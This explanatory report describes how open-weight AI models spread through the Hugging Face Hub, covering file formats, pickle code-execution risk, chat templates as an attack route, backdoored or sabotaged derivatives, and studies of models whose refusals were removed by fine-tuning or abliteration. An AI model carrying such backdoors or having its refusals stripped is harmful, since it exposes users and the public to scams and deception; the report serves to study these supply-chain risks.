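# How open-weight AI models spread, and how altered or sabotaged models and code reach the software built on them

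## What people download when they download an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run, change and republish. The parameters, or weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that the developer sets through training and that determine what the model computes from a given input. Anyone with a copy can run it without an account with the developer or a connection to its servers, and the developer has no practical way to recall it.

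People share open-weight models mainly through the Hugging Face Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models there at over two million. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries, people and organisations who shrink, retrain or repackage well-known models and publish the results under their own names. Many users therefore get their copy from an intermediary rather than from the original developer.

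Programmers use the term "software supply chain" for the components a program needs to run (its dependencies), the people who make them, and the channels through which they arrive. Suppose an insurer wants an application to summarise customers' letters. Its programmer installs a library, a ready-made package of code, for summarising text. On first use, the library downloads a language model from a hub. A university group made that model by retraining a larger one published by a company. The programmer chose only the library, but her application now also depends on the work of the university group and the company, and she may never have heard of either.

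Software can keep downloading a model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues cite the example of OPT-125M, a small model downloaded by the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models.

### The files in a repository

A model on a hub is stored in a repository, a folder that holds the model's files and the history of every change to them. The weights take up nearly all the space. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used Python library for loading models, splits very large sets of weights across several files and adds an index that maps each parameter to its file.

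On their own, weights are just numbers. The configuration file, usually config.json, describes the network they belong to, including how many layers it has and how large its vocabulary is. Hugging Face's *Loading models* distinguishes the architecture, or skeleton, of a model from a checkpoint, which is one set of weights for that architecture. Two models can have the same architecture but entirely different weights.

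The download also includes the tokenizer files. A language model works on numbered tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and these files contain the list of tokens and the rules for splitting text into them. A different tokenizer would turn the same sentence into different numbers.

Chat models need one more file or setting, the chat template. This is a small program that turns a conversation into one long text, with special markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. It is needed because a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

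Templates are programs written in Jinja, a language that allows Python-like code with loops and conditions, as Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* gives a harmless example. If the user switches off step-by-step reasoning, the Qwen-3 template inserts an empty reasoning passage at the start of the model's answer, so the model goes straight to its reply. The template for QwQ, a related model, opens a reasoning passage in every conversation. A few lines of text can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, which also makes templates a possible route for attack.

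Some repositories also contain Python code. If the library does not already support a model's design, the uploader can supply files that define its layers. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows how the "auto_map" entry in config.json points the library to that code.

The last item is the model card, a descriptive page in a file named README.md. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. It also has a field where the uploader can name the model this one was derived from. Uploaders can publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, and any card they include is their own account of the model.

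### Open weights and open source

These files need not include the training data or the training code. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, even if they publish nothing else. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers to disclose more about how they made a model before it counts as open-source. Longpre and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the developer disclosed the training data. By their count, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, the first year in which models without such disclosure were downloaded more than open-source ones.

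The weights are enough to run or adapt a model, but they are a poor substitute for the training data if a user wants to know what went into it. A programmer can read a suspicious program's source code line by line, but nobody can read a billion weights that way. Without the data and training code, outsiders also cannot repeat the training and compare the results.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

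The format of the weights matters because it decides what opening the file can do.

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to a file and restoring them. It was long the usual way to store the weights of models made with PyTorch, a common framework for building models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that Python carries out in order when it opens the file. Those instructions can call functions, so whoever made the file can run code on the machine of anyone who opens it. Python's documentation warns users to open only pickles they trust.

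Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove that risk, and its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on the Hub. A safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 MB, which describes the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers. Loading one cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, but the file can still contain weights that make a model behave badly.

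GGUF is a file format for people who run models on their own computers, often with a program called llama.cpp. A single file contains the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, so the user doesn't have to supply anything else. A model may have several templates, such as one for use with external tools and one for use without them, according to NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, a post by the developers of an inference engine. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, also provides optional fields for the parent model, its author and the person who quantized the new model (stored its weights with fewer bits).

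### One ordinary load

The summarising library that the insurer uses has a line that loads a model by name through Transformers. The name is made up of an account name and a model name, separated by a slash. The programmer has probably not checked that the library's author wrote the right name, or that the account still belongs to the people he had in mind, but she already depends on both.

When a programmer requests a model by name without specifying a version, Hugging Face's software downloads it from the branch called "main", which normally contains whatever the owner put there most recently. Two identical installations a month apart can therefore fetch different files. The programmer can prevent this by pinning the download, which means adding the identifier of one exact recorded state of the repository. Later changes then no longer reach her automatically, but she will still download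 any file that was already bad in the state she chose.

Transformers then downloads the files and reads the configuration to pick the matching network design. Usually the code for that design is part of Transformers, and the programmer relies on the uploader only for the design's dimensions. If the configuration points to Python files in the repository, the model loads only if the programmer has turned on an option called "trust_remote_code", which lets a stranger's code run on her machine and is off by default. Hugging Face advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. It scans every repository for malware but still urges extra caution with custom models.

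Once the design is settled, the library builds the network. At first the weights are random, or left out to save memory, so the network can't do anything useful yet. The library then opens the weight files and copies each table of numbers into its place. It uses safetensors files if the repository has them. If there is only a pickle file, the safety of loading it depends on what the file contains and how far the software restricts it. In either format, the software can check that a table has the right name and size, but not that its numbers are the ones the original developer trained.

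A separate call loads the tokenizer along with the chat template. When a customer's letter arrives, the template wraps it in the expected markers and the tokenizer turns the result into numbers. Few users look at this wrapped text, although it is the model's only input.

In the last stage, software called an inference engine runs the network and produces the output one token at a time. Transformers can do this itself in a small script, but a service with many users more often relies on a specialised engine such as vLLM. Such an engine generally reads the repository's files itself, so a second program has to handle all of them correctly. The engine also has its own authors and dependencies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) accordingly treats weights, adapters, tokenizer files and inference code together, as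 components whose packaging and distribution determine whether users can trust them.

### Ways of making one model from another

The insurer's model was a derivative, meaning somebody made it from an existing model, called its base model. People make derivatives by several methods, often using more than one in sequence.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on new data, such as a few thousand letters paired with good summaries. It changes the weights but not the design, and normally produces a complete model that runs without the original model.

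**An adapter** is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when the two load together. In LoRA, the common type, the developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of numbers, and the software adds their product to a large table of the original weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 8 adapter for it, whose thin tables are 8 numbers wide, stores only 65,536. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, says the publisher must state the exact base model and revision because the adapter is useless without them.

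**A merge** combines the weights of two or more models into one, most simply by averaging them, and needs no new training data. Some people also call a model "merged" when its publisher has only added an adapter's changes to the weights of a single base model, which is a different operation.

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with seven billion weights from about 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, so it can run on a good laptop instead of needing a specialised graphics card. The rounding changes the weights slightly, which sometimes changes the model's answers. Hugging Face suggests that developers publish quantized versions in a separate repository, with a link to the original.

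**Conversion** changes a model's file format, for example from PyTorch's to GGUF, and is often combined with quantization. The converted model may differ from the original. ggml's specification requires only that the weights be "close or identical" to the original. According to the specification, software that uses the built-in tokenizer may also split text less accurately than the original tokenizer did.

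The Hub relies on the uploader to name a derivative's base model on the model card. Hugging Face's software then infers whether the derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version, unless the uploader specifies this.

### Repurposed, flawed and sabotaged models

Nearly every derivative is deliberately different from its parent, so alteration alone is no sign of trouble. A repurposed model is one that somebody has openly changed to do something its original developer did not intend. A hobbyist may retrain a polite assistant to play a villain in a game, or to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse, and say so on the model card. A model that answers those requests can harm other people, but it does not deceive the person who downloads it, because the model is as the card describes it.

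A model can also be flawed by accident. Someone converting it may copy the chat template from a related model that uses different markers, or set up the software so that it adds the opening marker twice. Either mistake makes the answers worse.

A sabotaged model is one whose weights or accompanying files somebody has secretly changed to harm whoever uses it. The change might add code that runs when someone opens the model, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly distinguish a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or that someone can set off by accident, from an attack, which is an adversary's intentional act.

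These cases are harder to tell apart than to define, because the definitions depend on what the maker intended and disclosed, and a file doesn't reliably record either. A template with a wrong marker looks the same whether its author was careless or malicious. A model can also fit more than one case. For example, somebody can take a popular repurposed model, hide a backdoor in it and republish it with the old model card.

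## Why open-weight models spread quickly

The number of public model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report that Hugging Face published on 14 August. Most of these models reach very few people. But a successful one can spread to a great many machines within weeks, for mostly ordinary reasons, and by then other people will have published hundreds of versions of it.

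### Cheap copies and permissive licences

Training a large model takes a great deal of expensive hardware, but anyone with the files can then copy it like any other data. A model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is about 14 GB and takes roughly nineteen minutes to download on a 100-megabit home connection. The developer pays for training once, and further copies cost it almost nothing because the model hub serves the files and people who have them can pass them on.

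The licence determines whether a recipient may pass on a model's weights. Many model developers use standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Companies have dealt with these licences for decades, so they seldom need to negotiate before adopting a new model released under one. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's August report, many developers build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, partly because of its Apache 2.0 licence, and also because of its steady releases and range of sizes. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains the earlier success of Meta's Llama 3 in much the same way.

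The software removes most of the remaining work. The insurer's programmer can try another model by changing the name in one line of code, provided that Transformers supports the new model's design. That line runs wherever her program runs, including on her colleagues' laptops, the test server and every new machine in the data centre. One person's choice can therefore lead to thousands of downloads by machines whose owners didn't choose the model.

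### Models that fit on ordinary hardware

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer needs to hold its weights in memory. The amount is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. For seven billion weights at 16 bits:

7,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 14,000,000,000 bytes, or 14 GB

At 4 bits:

7,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 3,500,000,000 bytes, or 3.5 GB

Real 4-bit files are a little larger, but they still fit on a good laptop. In one of llama.cpp's simpler formats, each block of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 3.9 GB. The computer also needs some working memory for the conversation.

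People mostly download small models. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand follow, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads, and the 7-to-9-billion class alone accounts for a third. Across the whole Hub, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire. That count includes the small models that classify text or search for similar passages, which Lambert and Brand leave out.

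Some of this is because developers publish far more small models than large ones. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) cites a comparison that accounts for this by including only the ten most popular models in each size class. Among these, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

### Volunteers who republish converted builds

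Someone other than the original developer usually does the quantizing and converting. According to The AI Wire, Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models that were on the Hub in August 2026. The number of repositories marked as GGUF had grown by 464% over the preceding seven months, compared with 16% for those marked for Transformers.

A few of these republishers are now larger than most developers. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds and builds ready for fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that publishes converted models for a desktop program, had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind that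 year's most talked-about open model, had 9.6%.

This division of labour helps models spread faster because a developer does not have to plan for every kind of device. It can publish one set of weights, and within days strangers will have made versions for Apple laptops, small graphics cards and phones. Each version comes from a new account, which the user has to trust in addition to the developer.

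### A gap of months

Open models also trail closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service, by only an estimated few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index of capabilities, puts the average gap at four months. According to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site's technology desk, Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap at two to five months and the cost of open models at about a tenth that of closed ones in some uses.

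Mozilla and Hugging Face both promote open models, so Epoch's similar figure makes their estimates more credible. The estimates rest on benchmarks, though, and a four-month gap on a benchmark can be wider in practice. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, concedes that closed models still lead on the hardest problems. That lead may not matter to an insurer that uses a model to summarise letters.

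The short gap also means a stronger open model arrives every few months and sets off a new round of conversions and fine-tunes. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to choose the best one available.

### Measuring the growth

Lambert and Brand measure adoption by tracking about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and comparing), because small specialised models can dominate the figures without showing much about where the technology is going. For November 2023 to early July 2025, they used monthly counts that Hugging Face gave them for six leading developers. Since then, their own software has recorded each model's running total daily.

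By this measure, cumulative downloads rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, and those of American models from 177 million to 723 million.

The growth is hard to doubt, but the factor of six is less certain. Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes from the older data but not from the newer data, so some of the growth may be spikes that the same filter would have removed. In their method section, they also report "over 3 billion" downloads of the tracked models for the whole period, but their regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, and they don't explain the difference.

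They also counted new derivatives and found that Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The count depends on uploaders filling in the base-model field. It covers only the tracked models' derivatives with more than five downloads and leaves out GGUF re-uploads, so it misses most of the volunteers' conversions. Even so, a change that large suggests that developers starting new projects will switch base models within a year or two.

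Hugging Face's counts of Qwen derivatives are fairly consistent. The count was above 113,000 in March 2026 and 151,448 in August, with 180 to 210 new repositories a day. 凤凰网科技 reports more than 170,000 at the end of November, which is about what that daily rate would produce. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, since Hugging Face's March count passed 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name.

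### What a download counts

Alibaba claimed three billion downloads for Qwen over six months. Hugging Face's August report counted 2.045 billion for 2026 so far, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Neither figure measures how many users Qwen has.

The Hub counts each request for certain files in a model's repository as a download. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, citing Hugging Face's documentation, explains that one person or automated process can generate many downloads, and that some formats may count twice when somebody fetches a whole repository. For many models, the counted file is the small configuration file, so a program that already has the weights can add to the total just by checking for a newer version.

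Automated testing adds many more downloads. Programmers commonly set up a server to rebuild and test their software after every change, and if a test loads a model onto a fresh machine, each run counts as a download. The tests tend to use the smallest model that will work, which pushes small models up the rankings. Lambert and Brand suspect the effect is strongest for models with unusual designs, because a test suite may use one small model to stand in for every model of that design.

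Download totals depend heavily on the counting rule. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records, counted at most one download per user per day, and found 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models in a little over five years. According to The AI Wire, the public counter recorded 1.55 billion downloads of one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months of 2026.

Even careful estimates of model downloads can differ widely. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, report more than 500 million downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand report 476 million for all the Llama models they track from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand's filtering of download spikes may explain some of the difference.

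Other habits lower the download count. A bank that downloads a model once, saves it on its own servers and runs it for 50,000 employees adds one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and people in China often use ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, shows some of the use that download counts miss. In January 2026, a model that Xiaomi had published the month before handled 27.2% of the open-model text that Lambert and Brand could see there, without a matching rise in its Hub downloads.

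Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures of use show the same main trends as download counts. Longpre and colleagues also consider cleaned download counts the best evidence available, and they distrust OpenRouter's figures because its users and its selection of models are unrepresentative. Downloads are a reasonable guide to which model families are becoming more popular, but not to how many people or companies depend on a particular file.

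### Fast copying, slow replacement

Hugging Face's August report shows that few newly published models displace the ones people already use. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. Of the 25 most downloaded models, thirteen date from 2022 and none from 2026.

Some of those thirteen are probably older than that. A catalogue of Hub models that accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) contains no creation date earlier than 2 March 2022, although developers had been publishing models there since 2019. The Hub seems to have assigned that date to every older model.

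Hugging Face said in its spring report that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. But in the data of Longpre and colleagues, that percentage belongs to 2,875 models, which are all the models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025.

Engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release, according to the spring report. Only one model appears on both the August report's list of the 25 most downloaded models and its list of the 25 most liked.

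Copying a new model takes one line of code, but replacing an old one is slower because somebody has to notice that it is out of date, choose a successor, test it on the company's own material and take the blame if the results get worse. Companies also have little reason to replace a model that still works.

Embedding models are also hard to replace for a technical reason. Suppose the insurer has used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to index ten million letters, storing a list of 384 numbers for each. A different model would produce numbers that cannot be compared with the stored ones, so the insurer would have to process all ten million letters again before its search worked. The model is also named in tutorials, example code and the default settings of other people's libraries, which bring in new users who have never looked at the alternatives.

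Not all of this traffic represents real dependence. Longpre and colleagues attribute most downloads of models from before 2023 to neglected automatic software, and their main rankings count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. That limit is sensible for measuring popularity, but it leaves out a security risk, because a forgotten program that keeps loading an old model will still run whatever the files contain. If a model from 2022 has a dangerous flaw, a better model released by its developer in 2026 won't protect the machines that still download the old one.

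### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A developer can stop new downloads from its repository by deleting it, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. Many derivatives also contain a full set of weights, so the model would still exist in them even if every exact copy were deleted. Derivatives are harder to remove from a hub than exact copies because fine-tuning or quantization changes the file, so a simple comparison no longer matches it to the original.

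Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, within a week of announcing it. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, and some did, but the files stayed in circulation.

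On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, which used 4-bit weights to run the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary Apple laptop. On 13 March, 17 days after Meta's announcement, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the same small model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $600. They did not release the weights at first, but they did release their data and code, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could repeat the training.

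Nobody knows how many people copied the original LLaMA, since no hub counted downloads. Hobbyists largely ignored its licence, which suggests that a model's spread depends less on permission than on how easy the model is to copy and run. Companies had more to lose by ignoring the licence. In July 2023 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

It is also hard for a developer to withdraw an openly licensed model. Runway, an American company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Hub in 2022 and deleted its repository in August 2024, but other people uploaded copies. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created in the following year by their share of downloads. A repository named after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4%, and another labelled "archive" had 1.1%. The ranking counted these copies as new models, although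 the original dates from 2022.

This permanence is part of the appeal for users, because no supplier can withdraw or quietly alter a model they hold on their own machines. It also makes harmful releases hard to correct. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for everyone at once on its own servers, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, and the Hub's download rankings suggest that many people will not download it for years.

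### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, so the developer wanted the model to spread. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, far more than a laptop has. DeepSeek partly solved this by releasing six smaller models the same day, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1.

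About a week later, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that people had published more than 500 derivatives of R1 on the Hub. Together they had 2.5 million downloads, five times as many as the original. Within days, most downloads were therefore of versions published by someone other than DeepSeek, or of smaller models that shared some of R1's behavior.

People kept downloading R1 after the initial excitement faded. Longpre and colleagues rank it first among all models created in the year to August 2025, with 2.8% of those models' downloads. By 23 May 2026 it had 24.8 million downloads on the Hub, according to Lambert and Brand, the most of any model above 250 billion parameters. One of DeepSeek's smaller versions, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had 24.7 million. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, four months after the original, but a year later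 it had only 8.8 million.

R1 also led other companies to release models openly. Hugging Face's spring report describes this shift among Chinese firms after R1's success. Baidu, for instance, went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

### What slows the spread

The largest models are now too big for most people to download and run. The AI Wire reports that in 2026 the biggest open model from a Chinese developer had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, depending on the month. At 4 bits, the largest of these needs about 1.4 TB of memory, 400 times as much as a seven-billion-parameter model, and no ordinary office has a machine that can hold that much. The effect shows in Hugging Face's download counts for Qwen3.8, where the version with 2.4 trillion parameters has 27,000 downloads and the version with 27 billion has 7.67 million.

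Volunteers have converted even the largest models to GGUF, but few people own the hardware to load them. Most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it. The model can still become popular quickly, as Xiaomi's did on OpenRouter, but fewer people will have their own copies.

Licences also slow the spread of open-weight models, at least among businesses. Mistral, the leading European developer, released its Medium 3.5 model under a modified MIT licence with an exception based on revenue, according to Tech.eu, so a large company may have to check whether it needs to pay. TNW reports that Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that the Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best ones. Such limits could slow future releases but would have little effect on models people have already downloaded.

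Many companies also try an open model without putting it into production. In Mozilla survey figures that Tech.eu cites, 79% of developers use open models, but only 51% of those users get one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap mainly to trust and to the tools for running a model day to day, rather than to model performance.

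## How modified versions descend from a base model

The Hugging Face Hub records which models were made from which, and people usually describe this record as a family tree. Each model is a node, and each link, or edge, runs from a model to one that somebody made from it. The links come from the base-model tag, which uploaders fill in themselves.

A small example has five models. A company publishes a base model, and the university group that supplies the insurer fine-tunes it to summarise letters. A hobbyist then averages the weights of the fine-tune with those of the base model, so this merge has two parents. Finally, a volunteer publishes two quantized copies, one of the fine-tune and one of the merge. The tree now has five links, and all four derivatives lead back to the company's model. (Because the merge has two parents, a mathematician would call this a directed acyclic graph instead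 of a tree.)

The links help people work out how far a problem may have spread. If the university group discovers real customers' names in its training data, the merge and both quantized copies may reproduce those names too, while the company's base model is unaffected. But if the volunteer left the parent's name off the quantized merge, that copy looks like a new base model, and people following the links from the university's model won't find it.

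### Rebuilding the trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these links for all 1.86 million models then public on the Hub. They collected each model's metadata (the tags and other structured fields the Hub stores for it) and downloaded its model card. They drew a link wherever a tag named a parent.

One of their trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models. IBM's model has 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, and the other 128 models all descend from those two. Quantized copies seldom have descendants because people mostly make them to run rather than to develop further.

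Many families are broad and shallow, with most derivatives close to the original, but a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. Longpre and colleagues found that models at least two rounds of modification away from the original receive 7% of downloads, so long chains account for a small part of use. Still, anyone who downloads the last model in a chain depends on everyone who worked on the earlier ones.

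Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely related models resemble each other. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, such as the name of a licence. A term's number is higher if it appears often in that model's metadata and rarely elsewhere on the Hub. For two such lists, v and w, they calculated:

similarity = (v · w) ÷ (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists term by term and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Two models with no terms in common score 0, and two with the same terms in the same proportions score 1.

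Models from one family were much more alike than random pairs. Two fine-tunes of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes to the metadata would have the opposite effect, because each fine-tune would differ from the parent in its own way. People who fine-tune models must therefore tend to make the same changes.

Some of those changes probably come from popular training tools, which fill in tags and write model cards automatically. Two strangers who use the same tool will therefore publish similar descriptions. Laufer and colleagues compared only the descriptions, not the weights, which can be very different in two models with almost identical tags.

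### Licences, languages and documentation

A derivative's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of 320,065 links between a parent and a derivative. The changes mostly ran in one direction. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The licences that Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models mostly come early in that order, while MIT and Apache 2.0 come later.

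When derivatives of Gemma models list a different licence, for instance, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids some uses, such as generating pornography. Apache 2.0 and MIT don't restrict use in this way. An uploader generally can't cancel the original developer's terms by choosing a different licence, so the insurer's programmer could read "Apache 2.0" on a model card and still break terms she has never seen.

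Laufer and colleagues think the pattern shows that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement. Uploaders who carelessly pick the licence they know best would produce much the same pattern. Also, not every change breaches or loosens the terms. One Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use comes after Apache 2.0 in the researchers' own ordering.

Descriptions of large base models tend to list many languages, while those of their fine-tunes list one or a few, most often English. A fine-tune may still work in the unlisted languages, since the uploader may only have trained or tested it in English. But someone who needs Polish can't tell from the description whether the model still handles it well.

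A derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, a drop of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appear only on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, where users most need to know what new data went into the model. A short card may be enough for a quantized copy, because its users can read the original's card.

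The trees leave out every derivative whose uploader named no parent, and they don't link models of different sizes from one developer, such as the 0.5-billion- and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5. Uploaders who name a parent are probably more careful than those who don't, so the missing derivatives may be less well documented than the ones included.

### Models with their refusals removed

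The main example of open repurposing is a model changed to stop refusing requests, such as requests for help with a scam. Anyone who has the weights can undo much of the training behind those refusals, and people who do so usually put a word like "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name. Abliteration is an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal behind a model's refusals.

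In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the Hub for such words and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. He then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five originals. On average, the originals complied at least partly with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified models with 80.0%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The most compliant model was a merge, and one of its parents was another refusal-removed model from the test.

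GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers that he also judged himself. The comparison between original and modified models is less exact, because several of the 20 modified models come from base models that he didn't test. The "unsafe" prompts also vary widely, from requests for phishing messages to one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which Sokhansanj included because of China's rules on AI content. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain. Even the most compliant original, one of DeepSeek's small reasoning models, answered 39% of the prompts.

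The number of repositories overstates how many times somebody has removed a model's refusals, because one modified model can appear in several repositories. More than half of the repositories contain GGUF files, and one account, mradermacher, which publishes conversions in bulk, owns 18.5% of them. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which some uploaders use for models that still refuse harmful requests, and the search missed modified models whose names didn't indicate the change.

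More recent figures cover only abliterated models. The Hub listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American public radio network NPR. The report attributes the growth partly to new tools that automate abliteration. The whole Hub grew about fourfold between mid-2024 and mid-2026, so the number of abliterated models grew faster than the rest, but they still make up only about 0.2% of the total.

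In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the model family tree to find uncensored models whose descriptions don't identify them as such. The card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for example, doesn't mention whether it has safeguards, but its metadata lists a training dataset full of harmful content. Starting from about 1,200 known examples, the researchers' software used such links to classify 17,104 language models and labelled 11,598 of them uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of those, and all were uncensored.

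That total can't be compared with the other counts because Lin and colleagues include base models that never had any refusals to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. The repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million downloads altogether, only slightly more than one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Side effects of removing refusals

Sokhansanj describes these modifications as surgical and says the models perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, but his own test used only unsafe prompts. In a draft titled *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Fafuła (2026) tested whether abliteration also changes decisions unrelated to refusal.

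He compared two original models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with abliterated versions that the same Hub account, huihui-ai, had made. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the following week. There were 60 companies, 18 weeks and five repeats for each of the four models:

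60 × 18 × 5 × 4 = 21,600 decisions

Fafuła chose this task because hardly anyone can predict weekly share prices, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their tendencies rather than their skill. The original models also never refused to make a prediction, so any difference had to be a side effect of the modification.

The abliterated models were more optimistic than their originals. The Gemma version predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the Qwen version 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The difference appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. None of the four models showed real skill at the task.

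Each model also rated its own confidence from 0 to 1. Abliteration raised the Qwen model's average rating by 0.109 and lowered the Gemma model's by 0.008. Fafuła takes these opposite changes as evidence against the idea that uncensored models simply express themselves more freely. But the drop for Gemma is so small that it is safer to say that the same kind of edit affected one model's confidence a lot and the other's hardly at all. Either way, a developer can't assume that a side effect measured in one model will show up in another.

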